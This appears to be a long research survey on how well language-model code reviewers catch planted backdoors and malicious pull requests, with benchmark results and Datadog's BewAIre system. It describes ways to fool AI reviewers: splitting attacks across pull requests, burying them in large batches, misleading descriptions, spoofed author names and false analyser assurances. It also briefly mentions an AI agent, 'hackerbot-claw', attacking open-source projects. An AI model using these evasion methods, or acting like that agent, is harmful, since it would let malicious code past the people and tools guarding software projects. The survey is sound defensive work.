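These searches could give an early warning that code analysis cannot. Tan first merged an unreviewed pull request in December 2022, and there was no malicious code to find until he committed the backdoor 14 months later. Nealon advises maintainers to investigate such cases without presuming malice, since people can have honest reasons to use a pseudonym or take over a project quickly.

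## How well do language models detect deliberately planted flaws?

A language model can read code that a fuzzer never reaches and flag a change that breaks no written rule. In tests published between August and October 2026, models detected between a sixth and nearly all of the planted flaws. The rate depended on the model, how much code it had to review at once, and whether the evidence was in the changed lines or elsewhere in the project.

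### What a reviewer model receives

At a minimum, a reviewer model receives the diff and the author's description. These would show that the online shop's error reporter now attaches secret keys to its reports, but not where the reports go, because the line that sends them is in existing code outside the diff. A model with access to the repository can open that code and find that the reports go to an outside logging service. Some reviewer models can also search the commit history, build the program and run it, so they could make an order fail and check the report for the keys.

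A static analyser checks code against rules, while a reviewer model can also compare what a change does with its author's description and the program's purpose. When GPT-5 summarised the differences between two compiled versions of XZ's library, it called one of the backdoor's functions "atypical for liblzma". *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* gives this as a reason the model flagged the release. That judgement depends on knowing what a compression library normally does, so a rule about dangerous functions could not have produced it.

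Many flaws are visible only to a reader who understands the program's purpose. In *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran CodeQL, a widely used static analyser, with its standard security rules on 21 vulnerable pull requests. It found none of the flaws they were looking for. Many of the flaws in their collection were missing or faulty permission checks, and a general rule can't specify who should have access to what in a particular project.

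A model that looks for the purpose of a piece of code may invent an innocent one. Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026), in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries*, added a backdoor to dnsmasq, a program that assigns network addresses. The backdoor ran any command that arrived in a certain kind of network message. Claude Opus 4.6 found the right function and saw that it ran commands, but decided that this was probably dnsmasq's legitimate feature for running scripts. It never checked where the commands came from. Taint analysis does check this, which is a good reason to use both methods.

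### One pull request or a whole batch

*PRWeaver* (Wang, Cheng and Xie, 2026) tested whether reviewer models can detect an attack spread over several pull requests. The researchers used Claude Code, a coding agent, to write 208 attacks on ten open-source web projects, nearly all in Python. Each attack came with an exploit that succeeded against the altered program and failed against the original. The projects' own tests still passed. Most attacks had two or three parts, and the exploit failed if any part was missing.

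The researchers presented each attack in four ways to six combinations of review tool and model. An attack counted as detected only if the review named both the harm the attack made possible and a pull request that contributed to it. Another model judged whether each review met this standard, without knowing which system had written it.

| Model and review tool | Whole attack in one pull request | Split up | Split up, with 16 honest pull requests in between | Each part combined with an honest change |
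|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 79% | 79% | 66% | 69% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code | 67% | 71% | 65% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 mini in Copilot Code Review | 64% | 65% | 59% | 54% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in Copilot Code Review | 61% | 62% | 56% | 51% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in OpenCodeReview | 56% | 60% | 55% | 46% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash in OpenCodeReview | 42% | 47% | 34% | 29% |

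Splitting the attack into parts left detection the same or raised it by up to five points, perhaps because the reviewer had several chances to notice something. Combining each part with an honest change lowered detection by 10 to 18 points compared with splitting alone. Some of that drop may come from the description, which plausibly explained both changes. *SEVRA-BENCH* (2026) isolates the effect of descriptions by keeping the diff the same.

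In all these tests, the tools reviewed one pull request at a time. Detection fell most when they reviewed all the pull requests together. With 24 honest pull requests mixed in, the three tools using Claude Haiku 4.5 detected 50% to 60% of attacks when they reviewed each pull request separately, but only 16% to 22% when they received the whole batch at once. They detected 56% to 67% when they reviewed the attack in a single pass with no honest pull requests, so the extra material accounts for most of the difference.

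Wang and colleagues do not claim to know what inside the models causes this. Hiding the project's history made detection 4 to 11 points worse, so the presence of old changes in that history is probably not the problem. A reviewer seems to benefit from being able to look up earlier changes, but does badly when it has to judge them all at once.

A team should therefore have the model review each pull request as it arrives, with the history available, instead of relying on one large review before a release. It could also ask developers to keep unrelated changes in separate pull requests. But reviewing 24 honest pull requests separately gives the tool 24 chances to raise a false alarm, and Wang and colleagues report no false-alarm rate.

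Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and newer models may cope better with large batches. *CyberDual* (Yang, Lee et al., 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 on 143 attacks, each hidden among 50 to 199 real commits. The model caught 80% of them when given all the commits, and 90% when given only the altered commits and those that depended on them. A real team could not prepare the smaller set because it would not know which commits the attacker had altered. Reviewing commits as they arrive is the nearest practical equivalent.

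### The right verdict for the wrong reason

If a test scores only verdicts, it counts a blocked malicious change as a success even when the reviewer missed the planted flaw. One pull request to an automation platform let users resume a saved session by giving its identifier. The code checked that users had access to their own project but not that the session belonged to that project, so they could read and continue a session from someone else's project. CodeRabbit, a commercial AI reviewer, missed this flaw but blocked the pull request because of an unrelated problem with how the web page displayed a secret.

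The review might have stopped the real flaw if the team had discarded the change. But developers usually respond to a critical review by fixing the problem it describes and resubmitting the change. A malicious developer could fix the display problem and get the real flaw approved in the next round.

Chen and colleagues built a benchmark, MALPR-Bench, to measure this gap between verdict and diagnosis. It contains 89 vulnerable pull requests, which they call malicious, and 50 harmless ones. For each vulnerable pull request, they wrote down in advance what the flaw was and which facts in the code proved it. They then scored each review on three questions:

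1. **Verdict:** Did the reviewer block the change?
2. **Identification:** Did it describe the actual flaw, including the missing or broken protection and the consequence?
3. **Evidence:** Did it support that description with the right facts and places in the code?

They also built a reviewer, PRGuard, that separates these steps. PRGuard first gathers related code, such as functions that call the changed ones, and describes what the change does without looking for a flaw. It then proposes possible flaws. In a separate step, a model tests each proposed flaw against the code, for example by checking whether an attacker could reach the flaw. PRGuard blocks the change only if at least one proposed flaw passes this test.

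CodeRabbit and PRGuard, the latter running on the DeepSeek v4-pro model, reviewed the same 31 of the vulnerable pull requests. CodeRabbit blocked 24 and identified the flaw in 16, so a third of its blocks were for the wrong reason. PRGuard blocked 22 and identified the flaw in 22.

That looks like a clear win for PRGuard, but 12 of the 31 flaws were ones that an earlier run of PRGuard, with a different model, had discovered. Chen and colleagues warn that this selection favours the version that found them. Separating the two groups shows how much it matters:

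| Measure | PRGuard, other 19 flaws | CodeRabbit, other 19 flaws | PRGuard, 12 flaws it had discovered | CodeRabbit, same 12 flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked the change | 12 | 14 | 10 | 10 |
| Identified the flaw | 12 | 12 | 10 | 4 |
| Blocked it with the right flaw and evidence | 9 | 12 | 10 | 4 |

PRGuard's entire lead over CodeRabbit comes from flaws that PRGuard had already discovered. Both tools identified the same number of the other 19 flaws, and CodeRabbit gave adequate evidence more often. The study is good evidence that reviewers block changes for the wrong reason, but it only weakly supports the claim that PRGuard is the better tool.

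A review can also correctly describe a flaw without blocking the change. PRGuard with GPT-5.5 identified 54 flaws in the 63 vulnerable pull requests that PRGuard had neither learned from nor discovered, but it blocked only 43 of the changes. A team that read only the verdict would have merged at least 11 changes whose flaws the review had correctly described.

### Flaws that consist of missing code

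Some flaws are hard to identify because they consist of missing code. If a developer adds a page for editing orders but leaves out the check that the order belongs to the customer, every line in the diff may be correct. A reviewer has to realise that a check should be there, usually by finding a similar page that has one.

Of the 31 pull requests, 14 had a flaw of this kind. CodeRabbit and PRGuard each blocked nine of these pull requests, but PRGuard identified the missing check in nine cases and CodeRabbit in three. Nine of the 14 flaws were again PRGuard's own discoveries, so the size of this difference is doubtful too.

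A comparison within PRGuard's results is more convincing. In 37 test cases, Chen and colleagues had undone part of a real security fix, so the diff showed a protection being deleted. PRGuard identified all 37 flaws with each of its two models. In seven other cases, they kept most of a real fix but left out one of its checks, and PRGuard identified only three with each model. The difference is large, although the second group is small.

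PRGuard blocked more flawed pull requests when it was given more of the project than the diff. On 12 pull requests with missing checks, the diff-only version blocked one with GPT-5.5, for the wrong reason, and none with DeepSeek. The full version, with all its evidence and steps, blocked six with GPT-5.5 and five with DeepSeek. The two versions differed in several ways, so the improvement may not come from the extra code alone.

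Giving a model access to the whole repository may not be enough for it to find a flaw. Chen and colleagues also ran OpenAI's coding agent Codex twice on each of seven vulnerable pull requests, with access to the full repositories. In four cases, the evidence was in the files that the pull request changed, and Codex identified three of the flaws. In the other three cases, the evidence was in similar code with no direct link to the change. Codex blocked the change in four of the six runs on these cases but never identified the flaw. A project's developers could help by telling the model which operations always need a permission check and where to find a correct example.

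### How often they block harmless changes

The 50 harmless pull requests in MALPR-Bench each contain a complete version of a real security fix. PRGuard wrongly blocked five (10%) with GPT-5.5 and four (8%) with DeepSeek. CodeRabbit reviewed only six of the 50 and blocked none.

Even a false-positive rate of 8% would be too high for a tool that blocks changes automatically. PRGuard with DeepSeek blocked 49 of the 63 vulnerable pull requests, or 78%. At these rates, if one pull request in 1,000 were malicious, only about 1% of the pull requests it blocked would be malicious. The true share might be higher, because the harmless examples all involve security-sensitive code, which may be flagged more often than everyday code.

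Models rejected correct patches at a similar rate in a test on more ordinary code. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models, each at three levels of effort, on 90 patches to Django, a Python web framework. Overall, the models rejected the patch in 27 of 315 reviews of correct patches, or about 9%.

Verdicts also vary from one run to the next. When Chen and colleagues ran PRGuard twice on the same 44 vulnerable pull requests, up to a quarter of the verdicts changed. A team could run a reviewer more than once on its most sensitive code, but an attacker could also resubmit a change until it passes. The team should therefore keep earlier objections attached to a resubmitted change.

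### How well newer models do

PRWeaver and MALPR-Bench both used models that companies have since replaced. Most of their cases are web code, and the cases also differ from a real insider's work. A model wrote the attacks in PRWeaver. In MALPR-Bench, 44 of the 89 vulnerable pull requests undo or leave out part of a real fix, and the other 45 reproduce honest developers' mistakes.

Yang, Lee and colleagues tested newer models on attacks that other models had designed to get past review. Six attacking models produced 1,088 working attacks on 14 C or C++ libraries, including curl and xz. Each attack planted a memory error, and the researchers had an input that crashed the altered program. The reviewing model could read, run and repair the code but was not given that input. If the program still built after the review and the input no longer crashed it, the reviewing model had normally caught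 the attack.

Claude Sonnet 5 caught 85% of the attacks, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 88%, and GPT-6-Sol caught 91%. The table gives the share of attacks that still worked after review.

| Where the flaw was | Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-6-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| One commit doing a routine task | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| One commit resembling a real fix | 14% | 13% | 5% |
| Among 50 to 199 real commits | 24% | 17% | 19% |

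These rates are probably higher than a team could expect in practice, because the reviewers had instructions to look for exploitable memory errors. Other kinds of flaws may be harder to find. The researchers also did not measure how often the reviewers rejected harmless changes.

The missing false-alarm rate matters most for GPT-6-Sol. In 79 of the 100 attacks that survived its review, the model rejected the change but repaired the wrong code. A team that discarded every rejected change would have stopped those 79, leaving at most 21 of the 1,088 attacks. But in about nine out of ten of these wrong repairs, GPT-6-Sol's report didn't mention the planted code, so the model might also have rejected the honest version of the change.

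A larger test on real mistakes also found a gap between judging that a change is flawed and explaining why. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) object to creating test cases by undoing a later fix, because the resulting diff centres on the code that the fix repaired. They instead traced 265 vulnerabilities in programs such as Firefox and OpenSSL back to the changes that introduced them, and gave models those complete changes. A model received credit only if it explained the cause of the vulnerability.

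The four best models, Grok 4.6, GPT-6 sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, each found between 74% and 78% of the planted flaws. The weakest of the eight, MiniMax M3, found 32.5%. In 68% of the misses, the model had reported a different problem in a file that contained the flaw. On average, the models detected about half of the logic errors and nearly three quarters of the memory errors. A backdoor in a login routine is a logic flaw, so results on memory errors may not predict how well models would detect one.

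Nobody had disguised these flaws, which should make them easier to find than an insider's.

### What improves detection

More effort helps somewhat. In the Django test, Shen and colleagues counted 55 of the patches as wrong, although all had passed the usual tests. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of these at low effort and 45% at high effort. For 32 of the 55, it is debatable whether the original bug report required the behaviour that the patch got wrong, so accepting some of them may have been reasonable.

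How a reviewer uses its effort may matter more. Yang, Lee and colleagues found from the records of missed attacks that some reviewers had never looked at the planted lines. Among attacks hidden in many commits, this explains 38% of Sonnet 5's misses and 36% of GPT-6-Sol's. A review tool could easily prevent this by accepting an approval only after checking that the model has opened every changed line.

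Models also caught more attacks in reviews where they ran the code. On commits that resembled a real fix, Opus 4.8 caught about 70% of attacks when it ran nothing and 94% when it built or ran code. Sonnet 5 had written no test input of its own in 60% of its misses, compared with 27% of its catches. Running the project's existing tests did not help, which makes sense because an attacker can check in advance that those tests pass. These correlations don't establish that running code improves detection, because a model that already suspects a piece of code is more likely to test it.

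Adding a second model from another company as a reviewer may be the simplest improvement. GPT-6-Sol caught 69% of the attacks that Sonnet 5 missed, so the two together would have missed about 4%. All three reviewers missed 28 attacks, under 3% of the total. However, a second reviewer also adds its own false alarms.

Specialised security tools gave mixed results on the real mistakes. Yang, Yang and colleagues found that OpenAI's Codex Security lowered GPT-5.6 sol's detection rate by 8.3 points, mostly because it more often reported nothing. Anthropic's Defending Code tool raised Opus 5.5's rate by 7.7 points on the cases it completed, at about ten times the cost.

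### Changes like the one in XZ Utils

A review can look thorough and still miss a planted flaw. In one of the attacks on the xz library, Sonnet 5 ran all 22 of the project's tests and about 800,000 fuzzing attempts, and approved the code because nothing failed. According to Yang, Lee and colleagues, it had never opened the commits that contained the flaw. Opus 4.8 and GPT-6-Sol both caught the flaw. It was a memory error in readable code, whereas Jia Tan hid most of the real xz backdoor in binary test files.

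Tests on compiled programs are closer to the original attack, because a compiled program contains whatever the build script added. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* tested its method for comparing compiled versions on the XZ library, and also on 294 updates with planted malware and 98 clean ones. Using GPT-5 mini, the method detected 64% of the malicious updates with 98% precision, which implies about four false alarms. The malware was of three well-known types, including ransomware, so it should have been easier to recognise than a backdoor written for one particular program.

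Models do worse without an earlier version to compare. In the tests by Grabowski and colleagues, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 49% of the backdoors, and models reported nonexistent problems in 28% of their checks on clean programs. A later results table in Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* lists GPT-5.2 Codex at its highest effort setting with 46% detection and no false alarms, but the benchmark has only 33 tasks. Comparing versions lets the model ignore everything that stayed the same, which for XZ left 79 functions to examine.

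## How far do an author's name and description sway a reviewing model?

A reviewer model usually sees a pull request's metadata (its title, description, commit messages and author's name) as well as its code. A trusted developer has a real reputation, which a stranger would have to invent. Jia Tan had done two years of useful work on XZ Utils before committing the backdoor. An insider also knows the project well enough to write a plausible description. If a model gives weight to reputation and stated purpose, it may give the least scrutiny to changes from the people who could do the most damage.

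### Telling a model that the code is safe

*When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) measured how much reassurance changes a model's verdict. Six models each judged 247 files with a known vulnerability and 250 files in which developers had fixed one. Each model judged every file under five prompts, for 14,910 queries in all. One prompt was neutral. The other four suggested, weakly or strongly, that the file had a bug or that it had none. The table compares the neutral prompt with the strongest reassurance.

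| Model | Vulnerable files flagged: neutral | Vulnerable files flagged: reassured | Fixed files flagged: neutral | Fixed files flagged: reassured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 97% | 4% | 97% | 2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68% | 9% | 68% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97% | 54% | 95% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96% | 79% | 93% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 76% | 96% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96% | 89% | 88% | 71% |

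Reassurance lowered the detection rate by 7 to 94 percentage points. But the neutral detection rates were weak evidence that the models could recognize vulnerabilities, because the models flagged nearly as many fixed files as vulnerable ones. In a sample of 240 flags on fixed files, a quarter pointed to other, real bugs. Suggesting that a file had a bug changed little for most models, since they were already flagging almost every file.

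For the two newest models, reassurance removed more false alarms than detections. The researchers also checked whether each explanation named the real vulnerability. Sonnet 4.5's explanations did so for 42% of the vulnerable files it flagged under the neutral prompt and 59% under the reassuring one. Multiplying by the share it flagged gives correct diagnoses for about 41% of all the vulnerable files under the neutral prompt and 44% under the reassuring one. For Opus 4.5 the figures are 52% and 55%, so neither model lost correct diagnoses overall. GPT-4o mini, however, identified only eight of the 247 vulnerabilities under the reassuring prompt.

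Companies have since replaced all six models, and four of them were already old when the researchers tested them.

### The author's name

*Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) kept the code the same and changed what the prompt said about the code's author. Eight models judged 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions and their fixed versions. One test compared a principal security engineer with a newly hired junior developer. The other compared a long-time contributor who had thousands of accepted patches with a first-time contributor whose earlier work another project had rejected. Of these four descriptions, the long-time contributor is the closest match to a trusted developer.

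The five open models, which anyone can download, had detection rates 11 to 46 percentage points lower when the code supposedly came from the long-time contributor. For GPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the difference was about one point or less. Compared with the junior developer's name, the security engineer's name lowered the open models' detection rates by 13 to 24 points but raised GPT 5.2's by four. That increase may not reflect more careful review, because in nine cases where GPT 5.2 flagged a vulnerable function only under the engineer's name, it identified the real flaw in just two.

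False alarms rose and fell with detections almost one for one. When the code was attributed to the newcomer, LLaMA 3.3 flagged 46 percentage points more of the vulnerable functions and 45 points more of the harmless ones. The name made the model flag more code without making it better at telling vulnerable code from harmless code.

One could defend this influence, since a person's record is real evidence about their work. Shahriar and colleagues answer that reading harmless code more closely should not turn up more vulnerabilities in it. A good record also doesn't rule out malice, because a patient insider has one too.

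### Different descriptions of the same change

Newer models still show the effect when they review whole pull requests, but the best ones resist it fairly well. *SEVRA-BENCH* reversed 150 real security fixes and presented each resulting change with 15 kinds of misleading description. The reviewer models could read and search the repository, and their instructions did not mention security.

Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5 rejected roughly 70% or more of the changes under every kind of description. The other five models rejected fewer than 40% under the most misleading kinds and about half under the least misleading. Models were easier to mislead when a description relied on information they could not look up than when they could check the description against the diff.

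These rates come from a deliberately hard set, because the researchers kept only the 1,062 of 2,250 pull requests that Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4 nano had approved in a first round. Those two models were also among the eight tested, so the selection partly explains their low scores. The test also had no version with a plain description, which makes it hard to say how many approvals the misleading text caused.

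The weaker models' large swings between descriptions are better evidence that descriptions sway a reviewing model than GLM-5's results are. Of the changes that GLM-5 approved under the description that worked best on it, it rejected more than 80% under other descriptions. But GLM-5 rejects most changes anyway and reviewed each pull request only once, so chance could explain much of that figure.

Deception also works on the review tools that projects use. Alexopoulos and colleagues got Claude Code or CodeRabbit to approve 32 of 33 changes that restored known vulnerabilities. SC Media's *AI code reviewer fooled by spoofed developer identity* reports that a security firm got a Claude-based reviewer to approve malicious code submitted under a false name.

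### Hiding descriptions and names

The most direct defence is to remove the metadata before the model reviews the change. Alexopoulos and colleagues tried this on the 32 changes that the tools had failed to reject. They first hid only the description. If the tool still did not reject the change, they also hid the commit messages and code comments.

| Tool | Changes wrongly approved | Rejected with the description hidden | Rejected once messages and comments were hidden too | Still approved |
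|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 17 | 12 | 4 | 1 |
| CodeRabbit | 15 | 4 | 8 | 3 |

The tools had approved the last four even with a bare description, so persuasion did not cause those approvals. Hiding everything therefore worked in all 28 cases where persuasion had caused the approval. A team using CodeRabbit would have gained little from hiding the description alone.

This is the best result for any of the defences, but all the changes tested undid a known fix, so the evidence was mostly in the diff. A flaw that depends on the purpose of the change might be harder to see without a description. The test also included no harmless changes. Without the developer's reason for removing a check, a model may flag many honest removals.

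Hiding a description also removes evidence, because a mismatch between the description and the code can expose an attack. Claude Code approved one of the 33 changes when it had a bare description, but rejected the same change when a misleading description presented it as a security improvement. The model detected that the code removed the protection mentioned in the description. In *SEVRA-BENCH*, Claude Opus 4.7 flagged apparent deception in about a quarter of its reviews, for example by describing the justification as fabricated.

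A team could run one review with the description and one without, and have a person look at the change if either review flags it. This would keep both kinds of evidence, but the team would have to run a second review and handle its false alarms. None of these studies tested the combination.

Hiding the author's name is less of a loss than hiding the description, because a name contains no information about what the code does and the stronger models did no better with it. The model may still find the name in the commit history. Replacing the names there with neutral labels would be better than hiding the whole history, since reviewers in *PRWeaver* did worse without the history.

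### Telling the model to ignore them

Telling a model to ignore metadata is easier than removing the metadata, but much less reliable. Shahriar and colleagues took vulnerable functions that each model had correctly flagged and added misleading metadata. They then repeated the test with a general instruction to ignore metadata, and again with a more detailed instruction that listed the kinds of metadata and warned that the code's author might have written them. The table shows the share of these functions that each model now called safe.

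| Model | No instruction | General instruction | Detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 4 | 93% | 88% | 88% |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 97% | 87% | 69% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 93% | 83% | 49% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 89% | 87% | 68% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 75% | 64% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 27% | 6% |
| GPT 5.2 | 33% | 18% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16% | 21% | 25% |

The detailed instruction nearly solved the problem for GPT 5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The open models were still highly vulnerable with it, and it seems to have made Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly worse, which the researchers do not explain. Some of the smaller numbers may be due to chance, because a model that judges the same function twice will sometimes give a different verdict even without any persuasion. The test also leaves out harmless code, so the instruction may have worked partly by making models flag more code, whether or not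 it was malicious.

A team that relies on such an instruction should therefore test it on its own model, and test it again whenever the model changes.

### Verifying who made the change

Requiring signed commits should stop simple impersonation, but none of these studies measured how much it would help a reviewing model. Few developers sign their work; Shahriar and colleagues cite earlier research in which 95.4% of users did not sign a commit.

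In the false-name test that SC Media describes, the security firm had set the reviewer to automatically approve changes from well-known developers. A signature check would have exposed the impostor, but the reviewer would still have approved anything the real developer submitted.

Signatures could even make the review less effective against an insider, whose key is genuine, if the model is told that the author is "verified" and checks the code less carefully as a result. Ordinary software can check the signature and the author's permissions before the review starts, without passing the result to the model.

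### Treating every claim as unproven

*SEVRA-BENCH* instead recommends having the reviewer list the claims in a pull request and then test each one against the code, the tests and the history. This keeps the description but stops the model from accepting it without checking.

In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested a close equivalent. They had models judge single C and C++ functions with notes from a static analyser. They falsified some of the notes, either to report a missing safety check as present (a false assurance) or to report an existing check as missing (a false alarm).

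False assurances did more harm than false alarms. They significantly lowered detection in four of seven recent models, by 13 to 19 points compared with true notes about the same operations. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 had the largest drops. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the study's 11 model set-ups. They sometimes raised it, apparently because the model looked for the check and found it.

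The models could often have recognized false assurances. DeepSeek's chat model mostly failed to check them during an ordinary audit, disputing only 28%, compared with 80% of false alarms. When Liu and Gao asked it separately whether each claim was true, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and only 2% of the true ones.

One remedy is to word each assurance as a claim that still needs to be verified. When the assurances were false, this raised detection from 64% to 82% on the first set of functions, but by only seven percentage points on a second set, a gain that could easily be due to chance.

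A separate checking step held up better. It works like this:

1. One call to the model compares each claim with the code and quotes the line that decides it.
2. A second call reviews the code. It receives the confirmed claims, along with a separate list of the claims that the code contradicts.

This method raised the DeepSeek model's detection rate from 54% to 66% on 141 new vulnerable functions with false assurances, and it did not reduce performance when the assurances were true. The rate for Alibaba's Qwen-Plus rose from 78% to 84%, which may be due to chance. The method doubles the number of calls to the model.

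In these experiments, removing all assurances did not help against false ones, and it lowered detection by 10 points when they were true. In a smaller trial, showing the model which claims the code contradicted gained 13 points, while silently deleting those claims gained six. Letting the model reach a verdict before it saw any notes gained only five, which suggests that reading the code first is not enough to make a model resist persuasion.

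An analyser's note about one function is easier to check than a developer's account of a whole change. Some claims concern a past decision or another company's software, and the repository may hold no evidence for or against them. The reviewer should mark such claims as unproven and ask the author for evidence, such as a link to the decision or a test that fails without the change. An honest developer can usually supply this in a few minutes.

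Checking the claims in a description cannot reveal what the author left out. The commit messages for event-stream and the online shop's error reporter were accurate but omitted what mattered. A reviewer also has to list what the code does and ask the author to explain anything the description doesn't cover, such as why the error reports need to include the secret keys.

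## What happens when a model reviews every change in a working project?

Almost every change in a working project is harmless, whereas malicious changes make up a large share of most test sets. The number of changes also keeps growing. Chen and colleagues cite figures from GitHub showing that monthly commits on the platform rose from 1.4 billion in April 2026 to 2.9 billion in August, with almost 130 million pull requests merged each month.

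Coding assistants produce changes faster than people can read them. Gushchin and Brewer (2026), in *Lessons from building Sashiko, an agentic code review system*, argue that the speed of large open-source projects has always been limited by review rather than by writing code. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* reports that one reviewer quit because poor AI-written patches took up too much time. By November 2026, Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel project, thought the surge in AI-prompted patches might have peaked, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026).

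Published results are available for two reviewer models in daily use. Datadog, which sells monitoring and security software, runs BewAIre on its own code to look for malicious changes. Linux kernel developers use Sashiko to look for bugs.

### How BewAIre handles a pull request

Datadog's repositories receive nearly 10,000 pull requests a week. BewAIre began as an experiment at an internal hackday, and by 2025 it was checking all of them. Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues, in *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs*, describe how the first version worked:

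1. BewAIre collects each pull request merged into the main branch of any Datadog repository, public or private.
2. It extracts the diff and adds context, such as the author and the type of repository.
3. If the diff is very large, it splits it into pieces, between two files where possible.
4. A language model labels each piece malicious or benign and gives its reasons. One malicious piece is enough to make the whole pull request malicious.
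5. A malicious verdict alerts a security engineer, who investigates.

The team added the splitting step because verdicts got worse on large diffs. In experiments, reviewer models also miss more attacks when they receive many changes at once. The drawback of splitting is that the model judges each piece without seeing the others.

In *From single pull requests to full software packages*, Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues describe a later version with two stages. A cheap model screens every change, and a stronger one investigates only the changes the first flags as suspicious. The stronger model can open files, list earlier commits, look up the author's history and check whether someone reverted a suspicious commit to keep it out of the final diff.

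A change that the cheap model clears never reaches the stronger one. At one point the cheap model accepted web addresses that imitated Datadog's, because it had no way to look them up. The team fixed this with an ordinary program that compares every address in a change with a list of known imitations.

The stronger model's review of one real attack mentioned that the author's account was seven days old and had no followers. That is useful evidence against a stranger, but a long-serving employee's account would look reassuring. Some models are less likely to flag a flaw when the author has a good reputation, so a team using such a system should test how changing the author's name affects its verdicts.

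### From 10% false alarms to 0.03%

Datadog's early prototypes flagged more than 10% of harmless pull requests, which would be about 1,000 a week at the company's current volume. Over six months, the team reduced the rate to a reported 0.03%, or about three a week.

Lamb and colleagues described known false alarms in the model's instructions and excluded patterns they considered safe, such as demo environments. They also ran BewAIre in shadow mode for several months. During that time, security staff judged each alert as true or false and used the results to adjust the instructions. Colleagues whose job is to simulate attacks tried to deceive BewAIre. Lamb and colleagues found that better instructions and data helped more than switching to newer models.

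Every exclusion also creates code that BewAIre may ignore. The security team should therefore keep testing excluded areas with planted examples, and the developers whose code BewAIre checks should not be able to edit the exclusion list.

Lamb and colleagues give too little evidence for the 0.03% false-alarm rate. They list it among results on a curated collection and describe their test sample as "hundreds of PRs". A single false alarm among 999 harmless changes would be a rate of 0.1%. With no false alarms among 690 harmless changes, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, at the 95% confidence level. To show at that level that the rate is no higher than 0.03%, the team would need to test about 10,000 harmless changes without a false alarm.

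Datadog receives that many pull requests in a week, so its months in shadow mode could have provided the evidence. The figure may well be right, but nobody outside the company can check it without the counts.

The test of the two-stage version is described more precisely. On 690 diffs, adding the second stage raised accuracy from 97.4% to 99.86% and cut false alarms from 17 to zero. These percentages correspond to 18 errors before and one after, so both versions missed one malicious change. The second stage couldn't catch malicious changes that the first had missed, because it sees only what the first flags.

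### How many alerts would be real?

Lamb and colleagues do not give a detection rate for pull requests, but they report a balanced accuracy above 93.5%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless changes that the tool correctly clears. With a false-alarm rate of 0.03%, the tool clears 99.97% of harmless changes, so:

detection rate = 2 × 93.5% − 99.97% ≈ 87%

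This estimate probably rests on few examples. Ordinary accuracy was 99.3%, which fits the other two figures only if about 5% of the test changes were malicious. A set of 500 changes would then contain about 26 malicious ones, of which BewAIre missed three. With so few cases, the true detection rate could be between about 71% and 96%.

At 10,000 pull requests a week, a false-alarm rate of 0.03% produces 156 false alarms a year. If one pull request a year were malicious and BewAIre had an 87% chance of catching it, about one alert in 180 would be real on average. The table shows how this changes with other assumptions, keeping detection at 87%.

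| False-alarm rate | False alarms a year | Alerts for each real one, with one malicious change a year | Alerts for each real one, with ten a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, as in the early prototypes | 52,000 | 60,000 | 6,000 |
| 0.4%, the most that a clean test on 690 changes allows | 2,080 | 2,400 | 240 |
| 0.03%, as reported | 156 | 180 | 19 |
| 0.003%, ten times better | 16 | 19 | 3 |

The detection rate has much less effect on the team's workload. If BewAIre caught only half of malicious changes, about one alert in 310 would be real, and engineers would still examine about three alerts a week. But the company would miss half of attacks instead of one in eight.

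Three alerts a week is little work, even if only one in 180 is real. If each took half an hour, the team would spend about 78 hours a year on false alarms. A bigger danger is that an engineer who has dismissed 179 false alerts will dismiss the real one too. Deliberate tests help because they make realistic attacks more common among the alerts than the calculation suggests. Doutre and colleagues report that BewAIre has also flagged penetration tests and the work of outside researchers paid to find flaws. If the testers record every attempt, the company can also count how many of these attacks BewAIre misses.

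The same false-alarm rate would be harder to manage across GitHub, where reviewing all 130 million pull requests merged each month would produce 39,000 false alarms.

### What BewAIre has caught

Lamb and colleagues describe two well-known attacks that BewAIre recognised. In one, an attacker used a stolen access token to add a malicious commit to tj-actions/changed-files, a widely used component for GitHub's CI system. The code collected secrets from the machines that ran it. BewAIre identified this theft and flagged a misleading commit message, a missing signature and text encoded to hide its meaning. In the other, an attacker stole a publishing token from Nx, a tool for building software.

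Neither project belongs to Datadog, and the team ran BewAIre on commits already known to be malicious. The team also reports that it detected every malicious commit in their collection that was linked to known attacks on npm packages. These results suggest that BewAIre would catch repeats of familiar attacks, but they are weaker evidence that it would catch a new one, because the team tuned it on attacks of this type.

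It has also caught live attacks. In February 2026 it flagged two malicious pull requests from "hackerbot-claw", an AI agent that was attacking open-source projects. In May it detected a malicious version of the npm package node-ipc within five minutes.

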